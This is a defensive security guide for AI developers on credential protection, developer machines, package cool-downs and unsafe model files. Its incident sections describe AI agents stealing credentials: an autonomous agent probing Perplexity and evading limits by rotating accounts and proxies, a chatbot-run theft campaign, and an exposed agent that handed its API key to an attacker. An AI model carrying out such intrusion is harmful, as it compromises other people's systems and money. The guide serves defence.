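GitHub's *Preparing to require two-factor authentication in your organization* recommends at least a week's notice, so the announcement comes in week 4. The total is 74 hours of staff time, or $7,400 if an hour costs $100.

The team needs 40 keys for staff, 4 for the emergency accounts and 4 spares. At an assumed $30 to $55 each, the 48 keys cost $1,440 to $2,640, so staff time costs roughly three to five times as much as the hardware. Subscriptions could cost more than either, because Hugging Face and GitHub offer single sign-on only on paid plans. After the rollout, an extra 30 seconds of logging in per person per working day adds up to about 38 hours a year across the team.

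Whether the rollout is worth it depends on what protection the team already has. At the low attack rate estimated from Microsoft's data, a team of 20 with no second factor can expect about one account takeover every two years. Leaving out subscriptions and the time spent on daily logins, a rollout that prevents nearly all takeovers pays for itself in the first year if the average takeover costs more than about $21,000.

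A team that already uses app codes everywhere gains almost nothing from keys at that rate. At the high rate, where everyone faces a relay attack each month, it could lose one to nine accounts a year without them.

### For a researcher working alone

A lone researcher can do most of this in an afternoon, using either two security keys or a synced passkey with a security key as a spare.

1. Protect the email account first, because it can reset most of the others. Use an address whose domain won't expire.
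2. Add both keys to the code host, the cloud provider's root account, the package registries and any paid AI services. Where a site accepts only app codes, use those.
3. Remove text messages as a login and recovery method wherever the site allows it.
4. Print the recovery codes and keep them away from the computer. Hugging Face saves them to a file called huggingface-recovery-codes.txt, which malware can easily find in a downloads folder.
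5. Let the browser keep GitHub's cookies between sessions. GitHub uses one to recognise a familiar device during recovery, and a browser that deletes its cookies every day never becomes one.
6. Close old accounts and remove applications that no longer need access.

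## How should API keys, access tokens and login sessions be protected?

A second factor protects only the login. After a developer logs in, her browser and tools rely on other credentials, mostly bearer tokens, and a thief who copies one can use it without logging in.

| Credential | What its holder can do | Where it usually sits | How long it lasts if nobody cancels it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
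| Session cookie | Continue someone's logged-in session on a website | The browser's files | Hours to weeks |
| API key | Use a paid service, such as an AI model, at the owner's expense | Scripts and settings files | Often for ever |
| Personal access token | Read or change code as the person who created it | Settings files or a password store | Days to a year, sometimes for ever |
| SSH key | Log in to servers and fetch code | A file in the user's home folder | Until someone removes the matching public key from the server |
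| OAuth grant | Act in a user's account on another service | The servers of the application's maker | Often until the user or an administrator withdraws it |
| Build-pipeline secret | Publish software or change running systems | The pipeline service | Often years |

When someone logs in with an SSH key, the server receives a signature made with the key, not the key itself, so an SSH key is not a bearer token. But a thief who copies the key file can make the same signatures unless the owner has protected the file with a passphrase.

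### How malware collects them

Infostealers, or password-stealing malware, usually work quickly. They search the places where common programs keep credentials and send whatever they find to the attacker. They rarely need administrator rights. Browsers encrypt cookies on disk, but a program running under the same user account can often get them decrypted.

Attackers also optimise infostealers for build pipelines. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) described one called DUSTMAKER, which TeamPCP, the group behind the Trivy and LiteLLM thefts in March, has used since April. Other infostealers now take the files in which coding assistants keep API keys as plain text, according to Mitchell's *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (2026).

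### The Vercel breach of April 2026

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, disclosed in April 2026 that an intruder had read some of its customers' secrets. The attack started at Context.ai, whose AI Office Suite let AI agents act in a user's other accounts. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work Google account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026).

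Around February, a Context.ai employee downloaded a video game cheat that installed an infostealer called Lumma. The malware stole the employee's Google login and logins for several of the company's technical services, according to RH-ISAC's *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility*. In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably copied its users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down the servers would not have cancelled the copied tokens, because someone has to tell Google to stop accepting them.

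According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the intruder used the access gained from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account, and from there got into the employee's Vercel account. Neither company has explained how the intruder used a token to take control of a whole account. Access to the employee's email may have been enough, since many services send login links and password resets by email.

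The intruder then moved through Vercel's systems and read customers' environment variables, the named settings that a hosting service passes to a program, which often include API keys and database passwords. Vercel encrypts all of these variables in storage, but its systems would decrypt on request any that customers had not marked as "sensitive". In Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026), Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, confirmed that the attacker gained further access by listing the non-sensitive variables. Encryption in storage protects data on stolen disks, but not from an intruder who has an employee's access.

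The attacker's first steps needed only common malware and a permission that an employee had already granted. Vercel called the attacker "highly sophisticated", citing their speed and knowledge of its product, and that may be true of the later steps. Context.ai pointed out that Vercel's Google settings appeared to allow such a broad grant. Vercel could have prevented the breach by blocking unapproved applications, and Context.ai could have prevented it by cancelling every token when it found the intruder.

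Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers and later found a few more by searching its logs more widely. It closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it. In its bulletin, Vercel advises customers to turn on multi-factor authentication. This is sensible in general but would not have protected the variables, because the intruder read them from inside Vercel.

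### How often secrets leak

Many credentials leak without any malware, because developers paste them into code and publish it. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans commits (saved sets of changes) on public GitHub. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28,649,024 new leaked credentials in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and the largest yearly rise since the reports began.

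GitHub's growth accounts for the rise in leaks. GitGuardian also reported that the number of active developers on public GitHub grew by 33% in 2025 and the number of public commits by 43%, so leaks per developer hardly changed and leaks per commit fell by about 6%. Since 2021, however, leaks have grown by 152% and the number of developers by 98%. The average developer now leaks about 27% more, either because developers have become somewhat more careless or because their work involves more keys.

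GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services, up 81% in a year. They make up less than 5% of all the leaks it found, but an AI key is easy to turn into money. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reported that commits written with AI assistants leaked secrets twice as often as other commits. The comparison does not separate the assistants' effect from that of their users, some of whom are new to programming.

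A leaked key stops working once its owner cancels it, but many owners don't. According to daily.dev (2026), GitGuardian found that 64% of the valid secrets leaked in 2022 still worked in 2026.

In a November 2025 study of the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, the cloud security company Wiz reported that 65% had leaked secrets that it could verify. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* applies this figure to all 50 firms, but 65% of 50 is 32.5, which is not a whole number. CyberMaterial's *Forbes AI 50 Firms Leak Secrets* (2025) applies it only to the firms with a detectable presence on GitHub, which is more likely to be correct.

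SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub* reports that Wiz searched more deeply than the usual scanners do, including in old commits and deleted copies of repositories. One company with 14 members and no public repositories had leaked secrets, presumably through its members' personal accounts. Another with 60 public repositories had leaked none, so publishing code does not make leaks inevitable.

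xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two such leaks in 2025. In the first, an employee published a private key on GitHub, and it stayed there for two months. It opened models that xAI had customised to work with internal data from SpaceX and Musk's other companies, according to BeyondMachines' *DOGE employee exposes AI API keys in source code*. In the second, Marko Elez, a DOGE employee, uploaded a script containing an xAI key on 13 July. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key let anyone use more than four dozen of xAI's models. The newest was four days old. Neither key is known to have exposed model weights. Elez did not work for xAI, so a company that checks only its own staff's repositories would have missed the second leak.

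### Who looks for leaked keys

In June 2024, the security company Permiso published an Amazon cloud key on GitHub to see what would happen. KrebsOnSecurity's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) reported that attackers picked it up within minutes. They later used it to run a sexual role-play chatbot on Amazon's paid AI models, which answered more than 75,000 requests in two days.

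Amazon noticed the leaked key on the first day and told Permiso, but didn't restrict it until 1 August, more than five weeks later, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. The heavy use began about 40 days after the leak, which would be just after the restriction. Amazon replied, correctly, that Permiso had deliberately ignored good security practice, but the test still shows that an owner can't count on the provider to disable a leaked key in time.

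Attackers have since automated more of the search. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) described an intruder who got into an organisation's cloud account and used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a theft campaign from there, which collected thousands of other organisations' credentials in less than six hours. Google's researchers found a server that sorted more than 23,800 stolen secrets and checked which ones were valid. Google said in September that it had not yet seen criminals use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

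Two months later, an attacker came close to that. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, reported that an AI agent had spent about two weeks in October and November trying to steal credentials from its systems. The goal was access to two advanced models on Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) reported that requests peaked at about 48,000 in 13 minutes. When Perplexity limited one account, the agent switched to another, using more than 40 accounts and about 290 proxy addresses.

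The agent guessed the names of files that often contain secrets, such as ".aws/credentials", and Amazon's logs recorded 3,681 failed attempts. It also tried to make Perplexity's servers fetch an internal address that provides temporary cloud credentials. That failed because Perplexity checked the destination at the moment of connection, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). The agent also searched old commits and published software packages, much as Wiz had done.

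Perplexity found the attacker's server open to the public, with files about two other companies. At one, the agent had found a working OAuth token that someone had deleted from the code but left in the repository's history. It used the token to take administrative control of a customer's workspace and obtained temporary Amazon credentials, but these had no permission to use Bedrock. At the other company, it broke in through a demonstration system and collected passwords and cloud credentials, but could not reach the models either. NDTV Profit's *13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests* (2026) reported that Perplexity warned both companies on 4 November, while the intrusions were continuing. Perplexity cautioned that the agent's notes may overstate how far it got.

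Attackers want this access partly because they can resell it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) described a service called Jet Night that offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate subscription. Google believes the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. One of its suppliers used a victim's keys to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, at a cost of nearly $1 million. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reported that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled in 2026, so demand is probably growing faster than supply.

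Small teams are also targets. A three-person team in Mexico that normally paid about $180 a month for Google's AI services was billed about $82,000 after someone misused its stolen API key for two days, according to Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*.

In March, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (METR, 2026). A researcher had put an AI agent on a personal cloud server, and a bug in the AI-written application had silently disabled its login page. The attacker found the page, asked the agent for its API key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of AI credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR did not notice because its own tests also involve heavy use and it had no bill to check.

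### Narrow permissions and early expiry

The simplest protection is to issue keys that have few permissions and expire soon. An attacker can do much less with a token that can read only one repository than with one that can change every repository. In the Perplexity attacker's other campaign, the agent obtained valid cloud credentials but couldn't access the models because a permission was missing. The main difficulty is that developers often don't know in advance which permissions a tool will need, so they grant all of them to avoid errors.

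An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a token. Suppose a token leaks at a random moment in its life, and the thief first tries it five minutes later. The average time for which the thief can use it, if nobody cancels it, is:

(L − d)² / 2L

where L is the token's lifetime and d is the thief's delay. For a one-hour token this is 55² / 120, or about 25 minutes. For a one-year token it is about six months. The table compares the two, using METR's three weeks as the time an owner takes to notice, and the average rate of spending in METR's case, about $1,190 an hour.

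| | One-hour token | One-year token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that it still works after 5 minutes | 92% | Over 99.99% |
| Chance that it still works after a day | 0% | 99.7% |
| Average time the thief can use it if nobody notices | 25 minutes | 6 months |
| Average time if the owner cancels it after three weeks | 25 minutes | 20 days |
| Average cost at METR's rate, cancelled after three weeks | About $500 | About $580,000 |

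The one-hour token gives almost complete protection against someone who finds it in an old commit, but little against a program that watches GitHub continuously. At the rate of Jet Night's supplier, about $125,000 an hour, even 25 minutes would cost about $52,000. A spending cap limits that loss, but METR had no way to set one when it lost its key. Alerts help less because a thief can avoid setting them off at first, as one group did by testing stolen keys with very small requests.

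Short-lived tokens also need something to renew them. If a program on the developer's laptop gets a new token every hour using a long-lived credential stored on the same laptop, malware will steal that credential instead. Short lifetimes limit the damage from theft only if the thief can't copy whatever renews the token.

### Secret stores and scanning

A secret store, or vault, keeps credentials in one protected place and gives each program only the ones it needs when it runs. Developers then don't need to put keys in code, and an administrator can replace a key once instead of searching for every copy. The store also records who read each credential. Vercel's "sensitive" setting offers part of this protection by preventing people from reading a value after it is saved.

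Even with a secrets vault, a program has to receive the secret to use it, and malicious code inside that program can then read it. The login to the vault also becomes a target, as it did at LastPass in 2022. Vaults work best for servers and pipelines. On a laptop, the operating system's keychain is better than a plain text file, but malware running as the user may be able to read its contents.

Scanners look for text that resembles a key. The most useful kind runs before the code leaves the developer's computer or when it reaches the code host, and blocks the upload if it finds one. Scanners recognise keys from major services well because those keys have distinctive beginnings, but they are worse at spotting ordinary passwords. A scanner that checks only new commits will miss secrets in old ones. When a scanner finds a key that is already public, thieves may have it too, since they found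 Permiso's bait within minutes.

### Credentials from a pipeline's own identity

A build pipeline can avoid stored publishing tokens altogether by proving which pipeline it is. PyPI and npm call this trusted publishing. It works as follows:

1. The maintainer tells the registry once which repository and which release script may publish the package.
2. When the release runs, the code host gives it a signed statement that names the repository and the script.
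3. The registry checks the signature and compares the names with those the maintainer entered.
4. If they match, the registry issues a token for that package alone, which on PyPI expires after 15 minutes.

When a package registry accepts a signed statement from the release pipeline and returns a temporary credential, there is no publishing token to steal between releases. With this setup, the long-lived tokens that attackers took from LiteLLM's pipeline in March 2026 would not have existed. Cloud providers accept similar signed statements and return temporary credentials, typically valid for an hour, so a training or test job doesn't need a permanent cloud key.

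The registry checks where a release comes from but not what it contains. Malicious code that runs inside the release job can take the publishing token and use it immediately. Attackers used a stolen publishing token to publish the poisoned TanStack packages. A team can reduce the risk by running the publishing step separately from tests and third-party tools, and by requiring a person to approve each release.

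### Sessions bound to a device

A site can tie a browser session to one computer, much like a device-bound passkey. At login, the browser creates a key pair in the computer's protected chip, and the site issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes. To renew the cookie, the browser must sign a new challenge with that key, so a stolen cookie stops working within minutes on the thief's computer. Google has built this into Chrome for Windows as Device Bound Session Credentials.

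It works only on sites that support it, and it does not protect API keys or tokens stored in files. Malware that stays on the computer can also send requests through the victim's own browser, though this takes more work than copying a file and is possible only while the machine is on and infected.

If a site does not support bound sessions, a team can make its sessions shorter and require a new touch of the security key before dangerous actions such as creating a token or adding a maintainer. Some companies also accept a token only from their own network addresses. That would stop a thief using the token from home, but the intruder in Google's six-hour case worked inside a victim's cloud, so the traffic came from legitimate addresses.

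### Reviewing OAuth grants

Google, Microsoft and GitHub let users see which applications can access their accounts and revoke that access. Administrators can also block every application until someone approves it, and this setting would have mattered most at Vercel. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that other administrators could search for it, and warned that the compromise might affect hundreds of users at many organisations.

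A reviewer can check what an application may do but can't easily tell how well its maker protects the tokens. It is also harder to refuse broad permissions to AI assistants than to most software, because they are useful mainly when they can read a person's mail, files and calendar. A reasonable compromise is to approve a few such products, refuse "Allow All" for accounts that can access code or production systems, and remove grants that nobody has used for a few months.

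### After a leak

The first instinct after publishing a key is to delete it from the code. This is the wrong place to start, because the key still works, and old versions remain in the repository's history and in other people's copies. The work should go in this order:

1. **Revoke the key.** If a live service depends on it, create a replacement and switch over first, but do it immediately. If malware took the key, disconnect the infected computer and work from a clean one, or the malware will steal the replacement too.
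2. **Check that the old key fails.** LiteLLM listed its exposed master key for revocation in May 2026 but never revoked it, and an attacker used it in October.
3. **Read the logs from the moment of the leak.** Look for anything the thief created, because revoking the original key does not remove it. METR's intruder added an SSH key to the server, and in other cases attackers created new accounts, one of them disguised as a tool for reducing bills.
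4. **Replace every other credential that the thief could have reached with the key.**
5. **Tell the service provider and anyone whose data the key opened.**
6. **Clean up.** Remove the key from the code and its history, and wipe infected machines after copying them for investigators.

METR followed roughly this order once it found the source. It revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped and copied the server, replaced the credentials on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. Vercel similarly told its customers to replace exposed secrets before deleting a project or account, because the secrets might still give access to their other systems.

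Aravind Srinivas, Perplexity's chief executive, listed clearing out deleted git history among the lessons of the attack on his company. This is worth doing, but it can be slow. It also can't remove copies that strangers have already downloaded, though those are harmless once the key no longer works.

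## How should a developer's computer be set up?

Most credential theft from developers relies on malware that runs on a computer its owner has already unlocked. A company can lock down a recruiter's laptop fairly tightly because a recruiter needs perhaps a dozen programs, which rarely change. A developer runs new code all day, much of it written by strangers. She often has administrator rights, which let her change the operating system, because many of her tools need them during installation. A rule that blocks every unfamiliar program also blocks her work, and she will look for a way around it.

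### Controls on the machine itself

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND list measures for protecting algorithmic insights and sort them into five security levels, each matched to a more capable class of attacker than the last. They describe the list as a rough guide, not a compliance checklist. The table shows the main measures for a developer's own computer.

| Measure | Starts at level | What it stops | What it misses |
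| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malware detection that watches behaviour | 1 | Programs that act like known attacks, for example by reading the browser's cookie files | Theft that finishes before anyone responds |
| Central management of laptops and phones | 2 | Missing updates and unsafe settings; staff can also wipe a lost device | Malware that needs no unpatched flaw |
| Disk encryption | 2 | Reading the disk of a stolen laptop | Malware on a laptop that its owner has unlocked |
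| List of approved browser extensions | 2 | Extensions that nobody has reviewed | An approved extension whose maker releases a malicious update |
| Filtering of internet addresses | 2 | Connections to addresses already known to be malicious | New addresses, and data sent out through sites such as GitHub |
| Temporary administrator rights | 3 | Malware that tries to change the system or switch off its defences | Theft of files that the developer can already read |
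| Ban on personal devices | 3 | Attacks through computers that the company doesn't manage | Attacks on company computers |
| Separate environment for unfamiliar code | 3 | A malicious repository that would reach files stored near it | Malicious code from a source that the developer trusts |

Without central management, a company can ask developers to encrypt their disks and install updates but can't tell who has done so. New settings also take time to reach every machine, and the two OpenAI devices infected in May 2026 had not yet received one. Anyone who controls the management system can run programs on every laptop, so its administrators need the strongest logins.

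Detection software records what each program does and stops it, or raises an alarm, when the pattern looks like an attack. Developers set off many false alarms because compilers and test scripts also start unknown programs and read key files. A credential stealer may finish within seconds, but the records still show which machines ran it and therefore which credentials to replace. Detection software's deep access to the system carries its own risk. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's product crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

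A list of allowed programs prevents everything else from running. On a developer's machine, the list has to include Python, Node.js and programs the developer has just compiled, so it won't stop most package malware, which runs as a script inside one of these programs. The list can still block some attacks. *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (The Hacker News, 2026) described malware that downloaded a separate program called Bun to run its code, and a strict list would have blocked Bun for developers who don't use it.

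Editor extensions need the same control as browser extensions. They normally run with the developer's full permissions, and editors often update them automatically. The May 2026 break-in at GitHub started with a poisoned editor extension. A company can approve a short list of extensions and turn off automatic updates, so that a malicious update doesn't reach every developer within hours.

People who manage the company's logins, its cloud account or access to the weights can do that work on a second computer with no email, general web browsing or package installs. Malware that a developer picks up while coding then can't use her administrator session, because she never opens that session on the machine she codes on. The second computer doesn't help if she approves a fraudulent request. For a small team, one inexpensive laptop is enough.

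### The Tensorlake release of October 2026

Tensorlake sells sandboxes, sealed-off environments where customers run AI agents and AI-written code. On 8 October 2026, a malicious version of its software kit, 0.5.144, appeared on npm. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), someone had added malicious files to the company's main repository the day before, under a maintainer's name. Tensorlake's own release process then published them.

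An npm package can contain install scripts, commands that run automatically on the developer's computer during installation. Many have legitimate uses, such as compiling code for a particular machine. The malicious version of the Tensorlake kit used one to start its malware, so the malware ran even if the developer never used the kit. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, noted that Tensorlake's sandboxes gave no protection because developers install the kit directly on their laptops and build servers.

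The malware was a worm, meaning it spread by itself. It stole npm and GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, SSH keys and the settings files of AI coding tools, then published infected versions of any packages the victim could release. It also added files to the victim's projects that restarted it when someone opened the project in Claude Code or VS Code, so uninstalling the package did not remove the malware.

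One component of the malware kept checking whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the owner revoked it, the component could run code that was apparently designed to wipe the victim's home directory. This complicates the usual advice to revoke a stolen token immediately. Mishcon de Reya recommends removing the malware first and then replacing credentials from a clean machine. Switching off the infected computer may be a quicker way to stop the malware from deleting files, but investigators lose whatever was in the computer's memory.

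Researchers detected the release about 11 minutes after publication. The package averages 12,000 downloads a week, so perhaps 13 copies were downloaded in that time, some of them by automated scanners. At LiteLLM's 3.4 million downloads a day, the number would have been about 26,000.

### Install scripts, lock files and mirrors

The most direct defence against the Tensorlake release was to block install scripts. GitHub made this the default in npm 12, released in July 2026. The package manager pnpm had done so eighteen months earlier, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. npm now skips an unapproved script, prints a warning and continues the installation (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). Some packages, including the browser-testing tool Playwright, need their scripts, so the developer has to approve them. npm shows the developer the command but not what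 it does. An attacker who takes over an already approved package may still be able to run code during installation.

Blocking install scripts does not stop malicious code that runs when a program loads the package. Microsoft's *unpacking asyncapi npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026) described such an attack, found about a week after npm 12 came out. The attacker had republished five versions of AsyncAPI packages within roughly 90 minutes. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* found the same method in May's poisoned Python packages.

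Projects often specify packages loosely, for example as "any 2.x version", and the package manager picks the newest one that fits. Pinning means naming one exact version. A lock file does this for every package in a project, including those that other packages need, and usually records a fingerprint of each file. A developer who installed from a lock file made before 8 October would have kept getting the older, clean Tensorlake release. But if a lock file is made or updated while a malicious release is the newest version that fits, it pins the malware.

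Scripts outside a project often have no lock file. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recounts a demonstration by SafeDep in which a harmless script named a package without specifying its version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the script, because the attacker could publish a malicious version of the package afterwards.

A company can also require developers to install packages from a private mirror, the company's own copy of the registry. The mirror can apply the same rules to everyone, and its logs show who downloaded what. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* recommends a filter that quarantines suspicious releases, a product Sonatype sells. A mirror that copies everything can increase the risk by keeping malicious packages after the registry has removed them. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) identified more than 4,500 malicious packages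 on major mirrors of PyPI.

Mirrors also have to handle public and private packages that share a name. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training models, kept a component called torchtriton on its own server. In December 2022, an attacker put a malicious package with the same name on PyPI, and Python's installer installed the public one. People who installed PyTorch's daily test builds between 25 and 30 December got the malware.

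Checking where a release came from would not have helped with Tensorlake, because Tensorlake's own process published the release. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a pnpm setting that refuses a release with weaker proof of origin than earlier ones. The setting flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases from past attacks, but the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding proof.

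### How a seven-day cool-down works against a short attack

A package cool-down keeps out a malicious release only if the release is taken down before the cool-down ends. Santos-Grueiro studied 41 malicious releases published with stolen credentials between 2018 and 2026 and found that they stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day cool-down would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day cool-down would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

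The table adds individual cases. Chalk, debug and Nx are widely used JavaScript packages. The figure for chalk and debug comes from GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, and the figure for Nx comes from *Dependency cooldowns*. *CHASE* (2026) describes the package in the last row, which stole Amazon cloud credentials.

| Malicious release | How long it lasted | Kept out by 1 day? | By 3 days? | By 7 days? |
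| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | 11 minutes to detection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | About 40 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | About 2 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nx, August 2025 | 4 to 5 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Longest known in Santos-Grueiro's sample | 2.5 days | No | Yes | Yes |
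| torchtriton, December 2022 | About 5 days | No | No | Yes |
| Credential stealer on PyPI, 2021 to 2024 | More than 3 years | No | No | No |

Suppose 50 developers each install the newest version of a package once a week at a random time, and a malicious version stays up for 3.1 hours. A week has 168 hours, so each developer has a 1.8% chance of installing it. The chance that at least one does is:

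1 − (1 − 3.1/168)^50, or about 61%

With a seven-day cool-down, the chance is zero, because the registry removes the release about 165 hours before any of their computers would accept it.

A three-day cool-down would have worked as well as a seven-day one for every release in Santos-Grueiro's sample with a known removal time. GitHub chose three days as the default for Dependabot, its bot that proposes package updates. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had already set a cool-down, most often of seven days, but they stressed that neither length has been shown to be best. The torchtriton case is a reason to prefer seven days, since malware published over a holiday may take longer to find. Anyone who needs daily test builds has to exempt those builds from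 the cool-down, but not the packages the builds depend on.

These samples contain only attacks that someone caught, so they make waiting look more effective than it is. The security engineer William Woodruff, who argued for cool-downs in November 2025, found that eight of the ten attacks he looked at lasted less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). GitHub acknowledges that cool-downs do little against backdoors that lie dormant.

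The settings also differ between tools. pnpm has a one-day cool-down by default, but it installs a version less than a day old if no older one fits. Recent versions of pnpm enforce the delay strictly if a developer sets it herself. npm's cool-down is off by default. The programmer Willison noted in March 2026 that pip, Python's standard installer, accepted only a fixed cutoff date, so a scheduled task had to keep updating it. A developer should set the rule for her whole computer, because a project's rule doesn't cover packages she installs outside that project.

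### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

A cool-down works only if someone discovers the malware during the wait. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, an essay against cool-downs, argues that they rely on people without one getting hacked first. If everyone waited seven days, the same malware might do its damage a week later.

This is only partly right, because automated scanners examine new releases without anyone falling victim first. SafeDep's scanner flagged the burst of infected packages in May 2026, and StepSecurity reported detecting malicious versions of SAP's packages within minutes. Both companies sell security products, but Tensorlake's 11 minutes is also hard to explain without scanning, since so few people could have installed it by then.

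The March attack on LiteLLM supports the objection, since engineers noticed it when their computers crashed. Scanners can miss new techniques because, as Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out, tools like Datadog's need rules that match the attacker's methods. In 2024, *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found 219 malicious packages on PyPI that were missing from two major databases. People had downloaded them 39,420 times in three months, or about 180 times each.

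If everyone adopted cool-downs, attackers would probably write more malware that stays quiet for a week or two. But scanners would have days instead of hours to find it, and maintainers would have time to notice a release they hadn't made. The essay proposes that registries hold every new release in a queue before distributing it, much as Debian Linux makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its testing version. This would protect everyone, including a developer who installs one package by hand. Until registries do this, a team is safer if it sets its own cool-down.

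### Delayed security fixes

A cool-down also delays security fixes. *YUL* (2026), a paper on how coding agents choose packages, warns that out-of-date packages expose a project to flaws that attackers already know and exploit. Publishing a fix often shows attackers where the flaw is, so a seven-day wait can leave a project exposed for a week after they learn of it.

GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that Dependabot proposes security updates immediately and delays only the others. A developer who installs packages by hand can check the security notice and exempt the fixed version from the wait, but she should exempt only that exact version, not the whole package. Santos-Grueiro gives an example from pnpm's check on proof of origin, where exempting all of Axios to admit a genuine release would also have admitted the attacker's next release.

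Delaying package updates matters less on a laptop than on a public server, because many package flaws are dangerous only where strangers can send data to the program. Browsers and operating systems should update promptly, because they handle untrusted web pages and files all day and a single company tests and signs each update.

### Model files, datasets and notebooks

AI developers also load files that look like data but can run code. Many older model files use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any Python function, so loading the file can run code that its creator put there. In January 2025, PyTorch changed its loading function to refuse most such instructions by default, but developers can turn this protection off. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores only numbers and a short description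 of their layout, so loading a safetensors file runs no code from it.

Some models come with Python code as well as weights. Hugging Face's software runs that code if the developer turns on trust_remote_code, an option people often copy from a model's instructions without reading the code. It is safer to read the code and then request that exact revision, because the author can change the code later. Datasets can carry code too, and the AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 started with a malicious dataset. A team that has to open an untrusted pickle file can do so in an isolated environment with no credentials or internet access, convert the weights to safetensors and use only the converted file.

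A notebook is a document that combines text, code and results. Running a stranger's notebook is as risky as running any other program from a stranger. If the user lets a hosted notebook open her cloud drive, any code in the notebook can read her files there. Notebooks can also leak secrets, because they save results with the code. If a researcher prints an API key while testing, the key may remain in the saved results even after she deletes the line that printed it.

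### Containers and remote machines

A development container is an isolated environment on a developer's laptop that holds one project and its packages. If a developer had installed the malicious Tensorlake release in a container, the malware would have found the project's source code and any token she had passed in, but not her browser's cookies or the SSH keys in her home folder.

Careless settings can undo this protection. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* described malware in 317 npm packages that tried to escape from containers through the Docker socket, which programs use to send commands to the container software Docker. Some developers share this socket with their containers for convenience, but a program that can use it can start a new container with access to the whole computer. Malware can also escape through the project folder. The files that the Tensorlake malware planted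 in projects could have run outside the container if the developer later opened the folder directly on her laptop.

With a remote development environment, the code, packages and credentials stay on a machine in the company's cloud, and the editor on the laptop connects to it. The company can rebuild that machine often and limit which addresses it contacts, and someone who steals the laptop gets little. Malware on the laptop can still use the open connection, and a remote machine with broad permissions becomes a target itself. Developers also can't work offline.

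Even copying an unfamiliar repository can be dangerous, because flaws in version-control software may let the repository run code immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend copying it in a separate environment.

### Rented GPU machines left open to the internet

Researchers often rent machines with graphics processors (GPUs) by the hour and set them up in a hurry. By default, the notebook software Jupyter accepts connections only from its own machine and requires a token. To reach it from a laptop, some people set it to accept connections from anywhere and turn the token off. Anyone who finds the address can then run commands, copy the model and use any credentials stored there. Automated scans constantly look for such machines, as Symantec's decoy AI server showed. Keeping test systems off the public internet is one of RAND's level 1 measures, which are meant to stop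 amateurs.

A safer method is an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that lets the developer use the remote notebook as if it were running on their laptop. It takes one command, and Jupyter can keep its default settings. The developer should also give the remote machine a short-lived credential for only the storage folder it needs, and delete the machine's disk afterwards. Some marketplaces rent out hardware owned by private individuals, who may be able to read everything on it, so a company should not put unreleased weights on those machines.

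### Travel and personal devices

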